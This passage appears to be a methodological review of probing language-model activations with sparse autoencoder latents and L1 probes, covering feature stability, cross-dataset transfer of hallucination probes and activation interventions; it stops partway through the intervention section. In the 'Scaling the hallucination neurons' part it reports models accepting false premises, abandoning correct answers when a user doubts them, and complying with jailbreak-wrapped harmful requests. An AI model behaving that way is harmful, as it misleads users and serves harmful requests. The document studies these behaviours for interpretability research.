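If one of an autoencoder's directions matches a task, a probe on the latents needs only one weight. But the autoencoder's training doesn't use the task's labels, so a match isn't guaranteed.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents help on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting spam to judging whether a headline made the front page. For each text, they recorded the last token's activations in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and converted them into latents, using dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. They selected the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activations differed most between the two classes, then fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression, which could remove some of the selected latents.

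Their filter uses raw values, so it favours latents with large values, as an L1 penalty does with unstandardised features. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, use the same filter to keep 1,024 latents and acknowledge this bias. They also cite Kantamneni and colleagues' results as showing that normalising the latents first helps when a probe uses fewer than 32 of them.

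The competing methods, which used the original activations, were logistic regression with an L2 penalty, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. In three of the five settings, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding latent probes to this set of methods helped. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, once with latent probes among the options and once without. The other two settings had noisy labels or shifted test data, which make validation scores misleading, so there they compared one latent probe directly with logistic regression.

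| Setting | What they varied | Result for latent probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; average AUROC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average improvement |
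| Shifted test data | 8 tasks with changes such as translation | Usually worse than logistic regression |

The negative result for scarce data is the most surprising, because if latents correspond to concepts, a probe should need fewer examples to find the right latent. In a partial repeat on Llama-3.1-8B, latent probes again didn't improve on the other methods.

On some tasks, a single latent worked well. One detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC above 0.99, and another identified basketball players with an AUROC of 0.94. But on nearly all tasks, the AUROC kept rising as the probe used more latents. It also rose with the number of latents the autoencoder kept active per token, which suggests that the sparser autoencoders discarded useful information.

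The living-room latent also shows how a probe can fail on shifted data. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the latent's AUROC fell to 0.64. It did not activate on the French phrase for "living room", so it detected something closer to the English words than to the concept.

An earlier study by other researchers had reported a small advantage for latent probes. It used one dataset and took each latent's maximum over all tokens instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which latent probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the competing methods access to all tokens as well, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%. On one hate-speech task, the AUROC was 0.722 for last-token logistic regression, 0.788 for pooled latents and 0.812 for the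 attention probe. Much of the apparent advantage of latents had come from seeing more of the text. (The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 datasets in their detailed results, although they describe a sample of 60.)

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They point out that one of the studies with positive results compared latent classifiers only with last-token activations, but they caution that pooling can't explain the whole disagreement, since the studies also differ in models, data and feature selection.

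Newer results have not reversed the finding. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known components, so label errors can't explain a poor score. Logistic regression on the raw activations detected the 4,096 most frequent components with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. The new type of autoencoder in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beats existing ones on a standard benchmark, but only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

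A single latent can predict a label well even if the autoencoder has not learned the concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, including versions in which some parts stayed random or close to their random starting values. Probes fitted to the best latent for each concept averaged 0.72 accuracy for the fully trained autoencoders and 0.69 for the restricted ones, with chance at 0.50. The researchers attribute this to the number of latents, which is large enough that some will correlate with a concept by chance. Repeating the selection on a dictionary with random directions is a useful control for any study that names individual latents.

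### Probes with readable weights

Latents are still attractive because many come with a short description, usually written by a language model shown texts that activate the latent. People can use these descriptions to interpret and question a probe's weights.

One small example is an elastic-net probe, published online in February 2026, that separates sentences about AI and computers from similar sentences about people, such as students learning from textbooks. An F-test first reduced about 16,000 latents to 2,000. Cross-validation then selected a pure L1 penalty, which left 82. The largest weight is on a latent described as references to innovation and technology, while one for artificial intelligence itself ranks twelfth. A latent for fortune cookies and superstitions has a negative weight. One can see this oddity, look for its cause in the data, and delete the latent, whereas it would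 not have been visible in a weight vector over raw activations.

However, some of the 82 selected latents probably fit chance patterns, because the probe had few training examples. The dataset had 64 pairs of sentences, and the reported accuracy of 88.5% is consistent with 23 correct answers out of 26 held-out sentences, which would leave about 100 for training. An L1 fit generally selects no more features than it has training examples, so 82 is a lot. The F-test also uses the labels, so it should be run only on the training data in each split.

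A latent's description can also be wrong. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, a latent described as mathematical or programming notation identified news topics with an AUROC of 0.99, which the researchers attribute to the length of the texts. Another latent recognised places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its description referred to researchers' names. Checking a latent's values on the probe's own data is safer than relying on its description.

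Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, use a similar method to find what parts of the human brain respond to. Eight people listened to 200 sentences in a high-resolution scanner. For each voxel, a small unit of the brain scan, the lasso selected latents of Gemma-2-2B that predicted the strength of the voxel's response. Before the lasso, an F-test cut the candidates from about 32,000 latents to 8,000. Afterwards, a ridge regression, which has an L2 penalty, refitted the selected latents. The refit always included surprisal, a measure of how improbable the words are under the language model. In the cross-validated tests, both selection steps used only the training sentences.

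On average the lasso selected 18 latents per voxel, and they predicted responses about as well as features chosen from the raw residual stream. Among 160 voxels that respond more to abstract sentences, 156 had a negative weight on a latent for scenery and locations, and 144 had a positive weight on one for emotions and relationships. Another frequently selected latent is active only on the first token of a sentence. Because Lepori and colleagues average over tokens, its value measures how many tokens the sentence has.

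To test whether the selection was stable, they split the sentences into two halves and repeated it on each. The lists of the 15 most often selected latents in each half shared 11 latents, a Jaccard similarity of 0.58. For the 19 latents on either list, they also counted the number of voxels for which each was selected. These counts correlated between the halves at 0.87 for voxels that prefer abstract sentences and 0.85 for voxels that prefer concrete ones. Because the counts are taken across voxels, they differ from the selection frequencies used in stability selection.

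Agreement for a single voxel was much lower, with average Jaccard similarities of 0.24 and 0.19. Two sets of 18 latents drawn at random from the whole dictionary would have a similarity of about 0.0003. But many of the selected latents are among the dictionary's 128 most general, and two random sets drawn from those alone would have a similarity of about 0.08. The data therefore give good evidence about what abstract voxels respond to as a group, but much weaker evidence about any particular voxel's list of latents.

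### Split and absorbed latents

Sparse autoencoders can divide information among latents in ways that make an L1 probe's results misleading. In splitting, several latents each cover part of a concept. For example, a dictionary might have separate latents for Italian cities, food and names instead of one for Italy.

As an illustration, suppose half of the texts are about Italy, and each of these activates exactly one of several Italy latents, which are equally common and silent on all other texts. If the latents are standardised and equal 1 when active, the probe's threshold for each of them is:

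| Number of Italy latents | Gap between class means (standard deviations) | Each latent enters at $\lambda$ | AUROC of one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

Together, the latents identify the topic perfectly in every row. But with 20 latents, a probe at $\lambda = 0.1$ would select none, and a researcher might conclude that the dictionary has no information about Italy. Unlike near-identical neurons, these latents cover different texts, so the probe needs all of them to identify the topic perfectly.

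A dictionary may also have no single latent for something the activations encode. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the model's full representation predicted the error in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the tests for this task. The information could be split over many latents or partly missing from the dictionary. Fitting a probe to all the latents would help distinguish these cases.

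In absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for cities and another for Paris. Because Paris is always a city, the autoencoder can include the city direction in the Paris latent and leave the city latent inactive on texts about Paris. The reconstruction is just as good and uses one fewer active latent.

The resulting gap is hard to notice in a probe's average score. If 2% of the texts about cities are about Paris, a city latent that misses all of them but is otherwise perfect still has an AUROC of 0.99. The Paris latent may not enter the probe, because it is so rarely active. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that, because of splitting and absorption, information can be present even when a latent for it is inactive. Checking the probe's errors by subgroup, such as by city, would show where a more specific latent is active instead of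 the general one.

### Dictionaries that change when retrained

A model's neurons are fixed once training ends, so everyone who studies the model can select from the same ones. Latents also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of latents active.

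Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Many latents reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between. The unstable latents were active less often and responded more to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them harmed the model's next-word predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity.

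Taken together, the unstable latents covered much the same part of the activation space in every dictionary, though their individual directions differed, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders often represent the same region in different coordinates. For an L1 probe, this is the rotation problem again. One dictionary may have a latent that lines up with the task, while in another the same information is spread across several latents.

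Stability selection on a single dictionary can't show whether the selected latents depend on the dictionary's training seed. Researchers could test this by repeating the selection on several dictionaries trained with different seeds and matching the selected latents by direction. They could also add up the selected latents' directions, each multiplied by its probe weight, to get one vector per dictionary in the model's activation space. These vectors may be similar even when the individual latents differ.

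One way to select latents is to keep only those that reappear across seeds. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested what such a filter would keep for Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. They scored the stability of 141 rarely active latents by each one's average cosine similarity to its match in two other dictionaries. For each latent, they then gave a language model four protein segments on which the latent was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. A latent passed if the model was right at least half the time, compared with one fifth by chance.

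Of the 141 latents, 17 passed. Stability was at least 0.5 for 17 latents, and 9 of these passed, compared with 8 of the other 124. Testing only the stable latents reduced evaluations per success from 8.3 to 1.9 but missed almost half the successes.

Five of the most interesting latents were unstable, with stabilities between 0.21 and 0.41. Four respond to zinc-binding sites in proteins, and one marks a histidine in a short sequence found in certain enzymes. Protein databases supported all five interpretations. The histidine latent found 9 of the 23 known examples in the data. Unlike many of GPT-2's unstable latents, these five didn't seem to reappear as different coordinates for a shared region, though five latents are too few to settle this.

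The link between stability and passing the test may also reflect the test more than the latents. The language model relied mostly on which amino acid was highlighted, and a simple rule based only on that was slightly more accurate (0.363 against 0.343). Jedryszek and Crook also tried a simpler filter that needs only one dictionary, ranking latents by how consistently they were active on the same amino acid. It found 12 successes in the first 17 evaluations, compared with 9 for stability. They devised this filter after examining the same latents, so it still needs a test on new ones.

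High stability across seeds is therefore evidence that autoencoders tend to find the same direction. It doesn't show whether that direction predicts a particular label, and Jedryszek and Crook note that only an intervention could show whether Boltz-1 uses it. It makes more sense to fit a sparse probe on all the latents and report the stability of those selected than to discard unstable ones beforehand.

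## Whether selected features carry over to other data

Features selected in every half-sample may still be specific to the dataset. Researchers can check this by applying the trained probe to new data with its weights unchanged and seeing whether it still predicts accurately, or by fitting a new probe on the new data and seeing whether it selects the same features. Either test can succeed when the other fails.

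### Why the two tests can disagree

Suppose neurons A and B are near-copies that both track false answers. A probe trained on trivia questions selects A, and one trained on medical questions happens to select B. The two probes share no features, but the trivia probe still works on medical questions because A tracks false answers there too.

Conversely, a probe can fail to transfer even when the selected features overlap perfectly. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 75% accuracy, whichever answer is correct, and one of its neurons is active only when it answers "yes". If "no" is the correct answer to three quarters of the questions, then "yes" makes up three quarters of the model's wrong answers but only one quarter of its right ones, so the neuron predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.75. In a second dataset, where "yes" is correct three quarters of the time, these shares are reversed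 and the AUROC is 0.25. An L1 probe could select only this neuron in both datasets, but with a positive weight in the first and a negative weight in the second. A probe trained on one dataset would then do worse than chance on the other.

A probe can rank new examples well but have its cut-off in the wrong place, which lowers accuracy but not AUROC. Gao and colleagues switch to AUROC when they apply their probes to base models, because instruction tuning changes the size of the activations.

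### From trivia to other questions

Gao and colleagues ran only the first test. They trained each hallucination probe on TriviaQA and tested it on new responses from four question sets, with equal numbers of false and faithful responses. The table shows each probe's accuracy in percent, with the accuracy of a probe on the same number of random neurons in brackets.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
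|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

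On average, accuracy falls from 79% on TriviaQA to 69% on NQ-Open and 71% on BioASQ, but the selected neurons still beat random ones by 12 to 13 points. This is good evidence that the selected neurons carry over between sets of short factual questions.

The NonExist results are harder to interpret. The questions are about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", so any confident answer is false. The faithful responses are presumably those in which the model admits that it doesn't know, which Gao and colleagues excluded from training. If so, a probe can score well by distinguishing these admissions from answers, and for Mistral 7B even a probe on random neurons reaches 80.9% accuracy.

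The probe for Llama 3.1 8B scores 43.1% on NonExist, which is below chance. A misplaced cut-off alone can't explain this, since putting every response in one class would still give 50% on balanced data. The probe must have flagged faithful responses about 14 percentage points more often than false ones. Gao and colleagues write that the selected neurons beat random ones in all settings, but they don't in this one.

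### Six domains and five models

In April 2026, Vaddi and Vaddi tested transfer between much less similar tasks. They asked five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of six domains, and labelled wrong answers as hallucinations. For each model, they trained one L1 probe per domain and tested each probe on all six domains. The AUROCs below are averages over the models.

| Domain | Task | Answer format | Probe from the same domain | Probes from the other five |
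|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | TriviaQA questions | Free text | 0.861 | 0.536 |
| Law | Identify a court's holding | Five options | 0.796 | 0.597 |
| Finance | Classify the sentiment of a phrase | Three classes | 0.811 | 0.568 |
| Science | School science questions | Four options | 0.802 | 0.590 |
| Morality | Judge whether an action is wrong | Two classes | 0.846 | 0.574 |
| Code | Detect a security flaw | Two classes | 0.585 | 0.515 |

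The average AUROC is 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Code is a poor test of transfer because a probe trained on code barely works even on code, but leaving it out only raises the averages to 0.82 and 0.59. The gap appears in every model, ranging from 0.160 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini.

Law and science are the exception. Probes trained on law reach 0.698 on science, and those trained on science reach 0.722 on law. In Mistral 7B, the values are 0.873 and 0.845. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both domains use the same kind of structured reasoning. But these are the only two multiple-choice datasets, so the probes may share neurons that respond to the choice among lettered options.

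Vaddi and Vaddi's tables for single models contain 150 cross-domain results, of which 42 are below 0.5. The lowest is 0.210, for a code probe tested on moral questions in Nemotron 4B. That test has only 66 examples, but if half of the answers were wrong, 0.210 is about four standard errors below chance. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that the mechanisms of hallucination in the two domains are anti-correlated. The neuron for "yes" suggests a simpler explanation. Code and moral questions both have two possible answers, and the more common correct answer may differ between the two domains. Comparing right and wrong answers separately within the "yes" responses and within the "no" responses would test this.

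Some of the high values are unreliable too. In Llama 3.1 8B, a TriviaQA probe reaches 0.876 on moral questions, higher than the probe trained on those questions, but that test has only 26 examples.

The study's main conclusion, that different domains involve different populations of neurons, concerns the second test. Vaddi and Vaddi report no overlap between the sets from different domains. Refits within one domain, with different random seeds, had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.467, so any overlap between domains should be compared with that figure rather than with 1.

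### How much the tasks and the sample size explain

With at most 1,000 examples and hundreds of thousands of features, many sets of neurons fit the training data about equally well. Some of these sets may track errors in general and others a quirk of the dataset, and the training data provide no basis for choosing between them. Scarce data can therefore hurt transfer more than performance on new questions from the same dataset. One could measure this by comparing the five seeds. If their AUROCs are similar within the domain but vary widely on other domains, the choice among these sets is part of the problem.

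Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, though, because Cavus and colleagues had a similar shortage when they re-tested Gemma 3 4B and found transfer in every direction. The last column below gives the number of neurons shared by independent fits on the two question sets.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | BioASQ | 0.868 | 0.781 | 4 |
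| BioASQ | TriviaQA | 0.626 | 0.502 | 4 |
| TriviaQA | NQ-Open | 0.721 | 0.653 | 1 |
| NQ-Open | TriviaQA | 0.684 | 0.622 | 1 |
| BioASQ | NQ-Open | 0.646 | 0.500 | 0 |
| NQ-Open | BioASQ | 0.809 | 0.540 | 0 |

No neuron is in all three sets. Overlap also predicts transfer poorly here. The pair with four shared neurons includes both the best and the worst transfer results, and the pair with none includes the second best. One would expect this if each fit selects a few neurons from a larger group of near-copies. The four shared neurons give a Jaccard similarity of 0.286, but even two refits on TriviaQA alone reached only 0.47.

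The BioASQ probe has the highest AUROC on its own questions (0.969 in this run) but transfers worst to other datasets. Its balanced accuracy on those datasets is no better than guessing, although it still ranks answers somewhat better than chance. Part of what it detects is probably specific to BioASQ.

All three of these question sets ask for short factual answers in free text, whereas no two of the six domains share both a subject and an answer format. The labels also differ, since a wrong sentiment class or a disputed moral judgement is an error but not an invented fact. These differences in task are the most plausible reason the two studies disagree, though the studies also differ in their models, how they compute neuron scores and how they filter questions. The six-domain study shows that a probe for one kind of error usually fails on a different kind of task, but it is only weak evidence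 that false factual answers about law and about science involve different neurons.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested both probe transfer and feature overlap on seven datasets, mainly using the 3,584 coordinates of the last hidden state of Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and biology or mathematics. The L1 probes for TriviaQA and NQ, which transferred well, shared over 30% of their selected coordinates, while most other pairs shared less than 15%. Here, unlike in Gemma, higher overlap coincided with better transfer. The right baseline for these percentages would be the overlap between two fits on the same task.

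Dense probes fail in the same way, so sparsity isn't the main cause. Azizian and colleagues found that L2-penalized probes with more similar weight vectors transferred better, but similarity explained only about a third of the variation. In the fake-citation study, Chen and colleagues trained L2 probes on the hidden states for each field of a reference, such as the title or authors. These probes reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on their own field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, although every field came from the same references. If the probes mainly detected hard topics, they would probably transfer better, because a topic with many wrong titles presumably has many wrong authors too.

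### Text generators that the probe has not seen

In the BERT study, Blicharz and Grunwald grouped 11 text generators into five families and held out one family at a time. They selected coordinates and trained L2 probes on the other four, then tested the probes on the held-out family.

| Held-out family | Accuracy, all 9,216 coordinates | Accuracy, selected coordinates | Share retained | Share of the gain over 50% retained |
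|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 88.6% | 76.3% | 86% | 68% |
| GPT | 98.2% | 88.8% | 90% | 80% |
| LLaMA | 99.7% | 93.7% | 94% | 88% |
| Mistral | 96.6% | 85.6% | 89% | 76% |
| MPT | 99.1% | 85.7% | 87% | 73% |

The 91 to 125 selected coordinates retain 86 to 94% of the accuracy, though a coin flip on balanced data would retain at least 50%. The last column corrects for this chance baseline. Transfer is still strong after the correction, but Blicharz and Grunwald don't compare it with random coordinate sets of the same size.

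The test may also be easier if several generators worked from the same human passages, because the probe may then have been trained on the held-out family's human texts. Holding out passages as well as families would prevent this.

Probes fit separately to different generators select mostly different coordinates. The stable sets for the six main generators have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.073, compared with 0.67 to 0.76 between fits for the same generator. Cohere and Mistral overlap most, at 0.244. Generators with instruction tuning share almost no coordinates with those without it. So even if a detector works on a new family, a fit on that family may select different coordinates.

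### What the probe may have selected instead

Azizian and colleagues plotted activations in two dimensions and found that they clustered first by task and only secondarily by whether the answer was right. A neuron that responds only to hard subjects can therefore appear to predict errors, even if whole topics are held out for testing, as in the fake-citation study. Measuring the AUROC within each topic would identify such neurons.

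*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that false responses tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more complex methods. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share of responses with hallucinations on one dataset rises from 0.27 in the shortest fifth to 0.85 in the longest. If the share rises evenly across the fifths in between, length alone gives an AUROC of about 0.74.

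A simple way to check whether a probe relies on answer length is to compute its AUROC within length bins. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports values of 0.955 to 0.980 for a detector in all four quarters of the length range, so that detector can't be relying mainly on length. A few of a probe's features could still track length, because this check evaluates the probe as a whole. To identify them, one can match the lengths of right and wrong answers in the training data, refit the probe, and see which features are no longer selected.

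**Wording and format.** *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six hallucination benchmarks, four of which put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of these four, a score that compared only the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model's activations. The same score was at chance on the two benchmarks where the model responded freely. Supervised probes on hidden states reached about 0.91 on one of those two, but none of the 22 methods tested exceeded 0.57 on the other. Any study that attributes a prediction to neurons should include a text-only baseline, which takes little compute.

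Blicharz and Grunwald checked their ten highest-weighted coordinates per generator against four text statistics, including word length and punctuation. The strongest correlation for each generator was between 0.41 and 0.54 in absolute value (16 to 29% of the variance), so no single statistic explains the coordinates. The correlation with word length is positive for some generators and negative for others, which they take as evidence against a general detector of complex words. But the sign differs only between coordinates, and the two coordinates that top the list for more than one generator have the same sign each time.

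The prompt can affect selection even when the questions stay the same. When Vaddi and Vaddi asked Phi-3.5-mini to reason step by step on TriviaQA, the number of selected neurons rose from 71 to 171. But they chose the penalty strength separately for each prompt, so a weaker penalty may explain some of the increase.

True statements are usually also the ones a user expects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates truth from expectation by telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement goes against the instructions. Probes that transferred well among five types of truth did poorly on this data. Reversing a suspected confounder is a stronger test than adding another ordinary dataset, which may well have the same confounder.

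The same approach could settle the question about law and science. Researchers could ask the TriviaQA and science questions in both free-text and multiple-choice form, and fit a probe on each of the four combinations. If probes carry over between subjects but not between formats, they have mostly selected features of the format. Repeating each fit on disjoint halves of its data would show how much overlap in selected features to expect when only the sample changes.

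## Whether the model uses the features a probe selects

A probe is a separate classifier, and nothing it computes goes back into the network. A non-zero weight therefore describes how the probe predicts a label and doesn't establish that the model relies on that feature. Experiments that tested whether models rely on selected features have given weak or conflicting results.

### From a weight to a cause

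Suppose an L1 probe for false answers selects neuron A, and researchers conclude that A makes the model give false answers. For that to be right, five things have to be true:

1. A's activation is associated with the label. This can fail because probes also give weight to features that only cancel noise in other features.
2. The network represents the information. A flexible probe can instead learn the task from its training labels.
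3. Later parts of the network respond to A. A neuron can carry information that nothing downstream depends on.
4. Their response affects the behaviour that the label describes. A neuron that tracks answer length might predict false answers and help the model decide when to stop writing, without affecting whether the answer is true.
5. A has more effect than other neurons would. If a random neuron does as much, there is no reason to single out A.

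The probe's held-out accuracy is evidence that the network represents the information, but it doesn't show that each selected feature is associated with the label. It also isn't evidence for or against the last three conditions, which researchers can test only by changing activations while the model runs.

### The largest weight can go to a useless neuron

An earlier example included a neuron that tracked only text length and still entered the probe. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and it can even get the largest weight of all. Let the outcome of a linear regression be a task signal $s$, and let $L$ be the length of the text, unrelated to $s$. Neurons F and G both mix the two, and H tracks length alone:

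$$F = 0.5s + 0.7L + 0.51e_1, \qquad G = 0.5s + 0.7L + 0.51e_2, \qquad H = L$$

The terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent noise, and all variables have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With unlimited data, the lasso gives these weights:

| $\lambda$ | Weight of F | Weight of G | Weight of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.21 | −0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.51 |
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.92 |

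H alone explains none of the outcome's variance. But adding H to F and G raises the explained variance from 29% to 66%, because the probe can then subtract the effect of length from F and G. When $\lambda$ is 0.1 or less, H has the largest absolute weight of any neuron. If $s$ stands for truth and the label marks false answers, all the signs flip. H then has a positive weight, so a rule that keeps neurons with positive weights would list it as a hallucination neuron.

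Setting H to zero in the unpenalised probe, without refitting, would make its predictions worse than a constant guess. Doing the same in the model might have no effect, since the model may never subtract length from F and G.

Haufe and colleagues (2014) warned brain-imaging researchers about this problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They proposed multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features, which gives each feature's covariance with the probe's output. For the unpenalised fit above, this gives 0.5 for F and G and 0 for H. The calculation takes little compute, so a study that publishes weights could publish these values too.

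In the BERT study of AI-written text, Blicharz and Grunwald compared a probe's weight vector with the difference between the average activations for AI and human text. The two vectors were almost at right angles, with cosine similarities between 0.06 and 0.14. If the coordinates were uncorrelated and equally variable, the vectors would point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1.

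The weights can't come from the L1 probe that selected the coordinates, although the table describes them that way. With $C = 0.005$ and 7,500 texts, that probe's absolute weights can add up to at most $nC\ln 2$, or about 26, but the reported weight vectors have lengths of 46 to 108. These weights probably come from a probe with a weaker penalty. The low cosines show that a coordinate's weight can be a poor guide to how much the coordinate's value differs between the classes, but they don't identify any particular suppressor.

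### Control tasks and neuron rankings

By 2019, researchers were training small neural networks as probes, and it was unclear how much of a high score came from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control tasks mentioned earlier, in which each word type has a random label. A probe that memorises these labels will also do well on new sentences. If each occurrence of a word had its own random label instead, any probe's held-out accuracy would be at chance.

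A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is one argument for simple probes.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption behind control tasks that a network can't encode random labels. Those labels depend only on the word, so activations that identify the word make the task easy for almost any probe. The paper's prompting-based probe reached about 94% on part-of-speech tagging and 74% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative measure, based on how compactly the labels can be described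 given the activations.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives each position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the shuffled control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they detect more than position.

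Control tasks test whether a probe's score reflects information in the network, but they don't show which neurons carry it. Researchers usually rank neurons with a probe and then test the ranking with the same probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that this mixes up the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking.

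A made-up example shows how the mix-up can reverse a comparison. Two probes each rank the neurons, and each then classifies examples using the top ten from both rankings:

| Classifier | Accuracy with ranking 1 | Accuracy with ranking 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | 88% | 92% |
| Probe 2 | 80% | 85% |

Ranking 2 is better with either classifier. But if each ranking is tested only with its own probe, ranking 1 appears better, at 88% against 85%. Retraining the same kind of classifier on every set of neurons avoids this problem. Gurnee and colleagues did so in 2023 when they compared selection methods.

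Antverg and Belinkov also showed that the information a network encodes differs from the information it uses. No choice of classifier can show which information the network uses, because a classifier only reads the activations.

### Four ways to change an activation

The studies below use four kinds of intervention:

- Suppression multiplies a neuron's activation by a number below 1. Multiplying by 0 removes its contribution to the layer's output.
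- Amplification multiplies the activation by a number above 1.
- Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, so it no longer varies with the input.
- Patching replaces the activation with its value on another input, such as a text from the opposite class.

Suppression and mean ablation test whether the model needs the neurons. They can miss neurons the model uses if near-copies elsewhere supply the same information. Patching tests whether changing the neurons is enough to change the output. Amplification can push activations well outside their normal range, so the resulting errors may be weak evidence of what the neurons do in ordinary use.

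### Scaling the hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of their hallucination neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in six models. They measured how often each model accepted a false premise in a question, accepted a false statement in the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, or complied with a harmful request wrapped in a jailbreak template. To test the effect of doubt, they replied to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and counted how often a right answer changed to a wrong one.

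Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four benchmarks. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If the unit is percentage points per unit of scaling, increasing the factor from 0 to 3 raised compliance by 7 to 9 points. Some curves were uneven, such as Gemma 3 4B's tendency to give in to doubt, which rose at first and then fell.

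Gao and colleagues describe no control in which they scaled random neurons, so it's unclear how much of the rise is specific to the selected ones. General damage to the model could also explain some of the results, because a damaged model may miss false premises or abandon correct answers. The lower compliance under suppression is harder to explain this way, unless incoherent responses counted as resistance.

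The benchmarks also measure compliance, whereas the probe used to select the neurons predicted false answers to trivia questions. Gao and colleagues argue that a model makes up facts because it is too eager to satisfy a request. If so, suppressing the neurons should also reduce false answers. Later studies tested this directly.

Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the activations of the neurons they had identified for each of six subject areas, using three models and 200 held-out questions per area. Setting the activations to zero raised the rate of false answers in the same area by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and tripling them lowered it by 0.06 points. If the test paired the 18 combinations of model and area, the p-value implies a standard error of about 0.2 points, so an average effect above 0.6 points is unlikely. The null result is therefore fairly precise, though opposite effects in different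 areas could cancel out.

Cavus and colleagues did find a statistically significant effect when they re-tested the method on two Gemma models. The table shows the share of correct answers:

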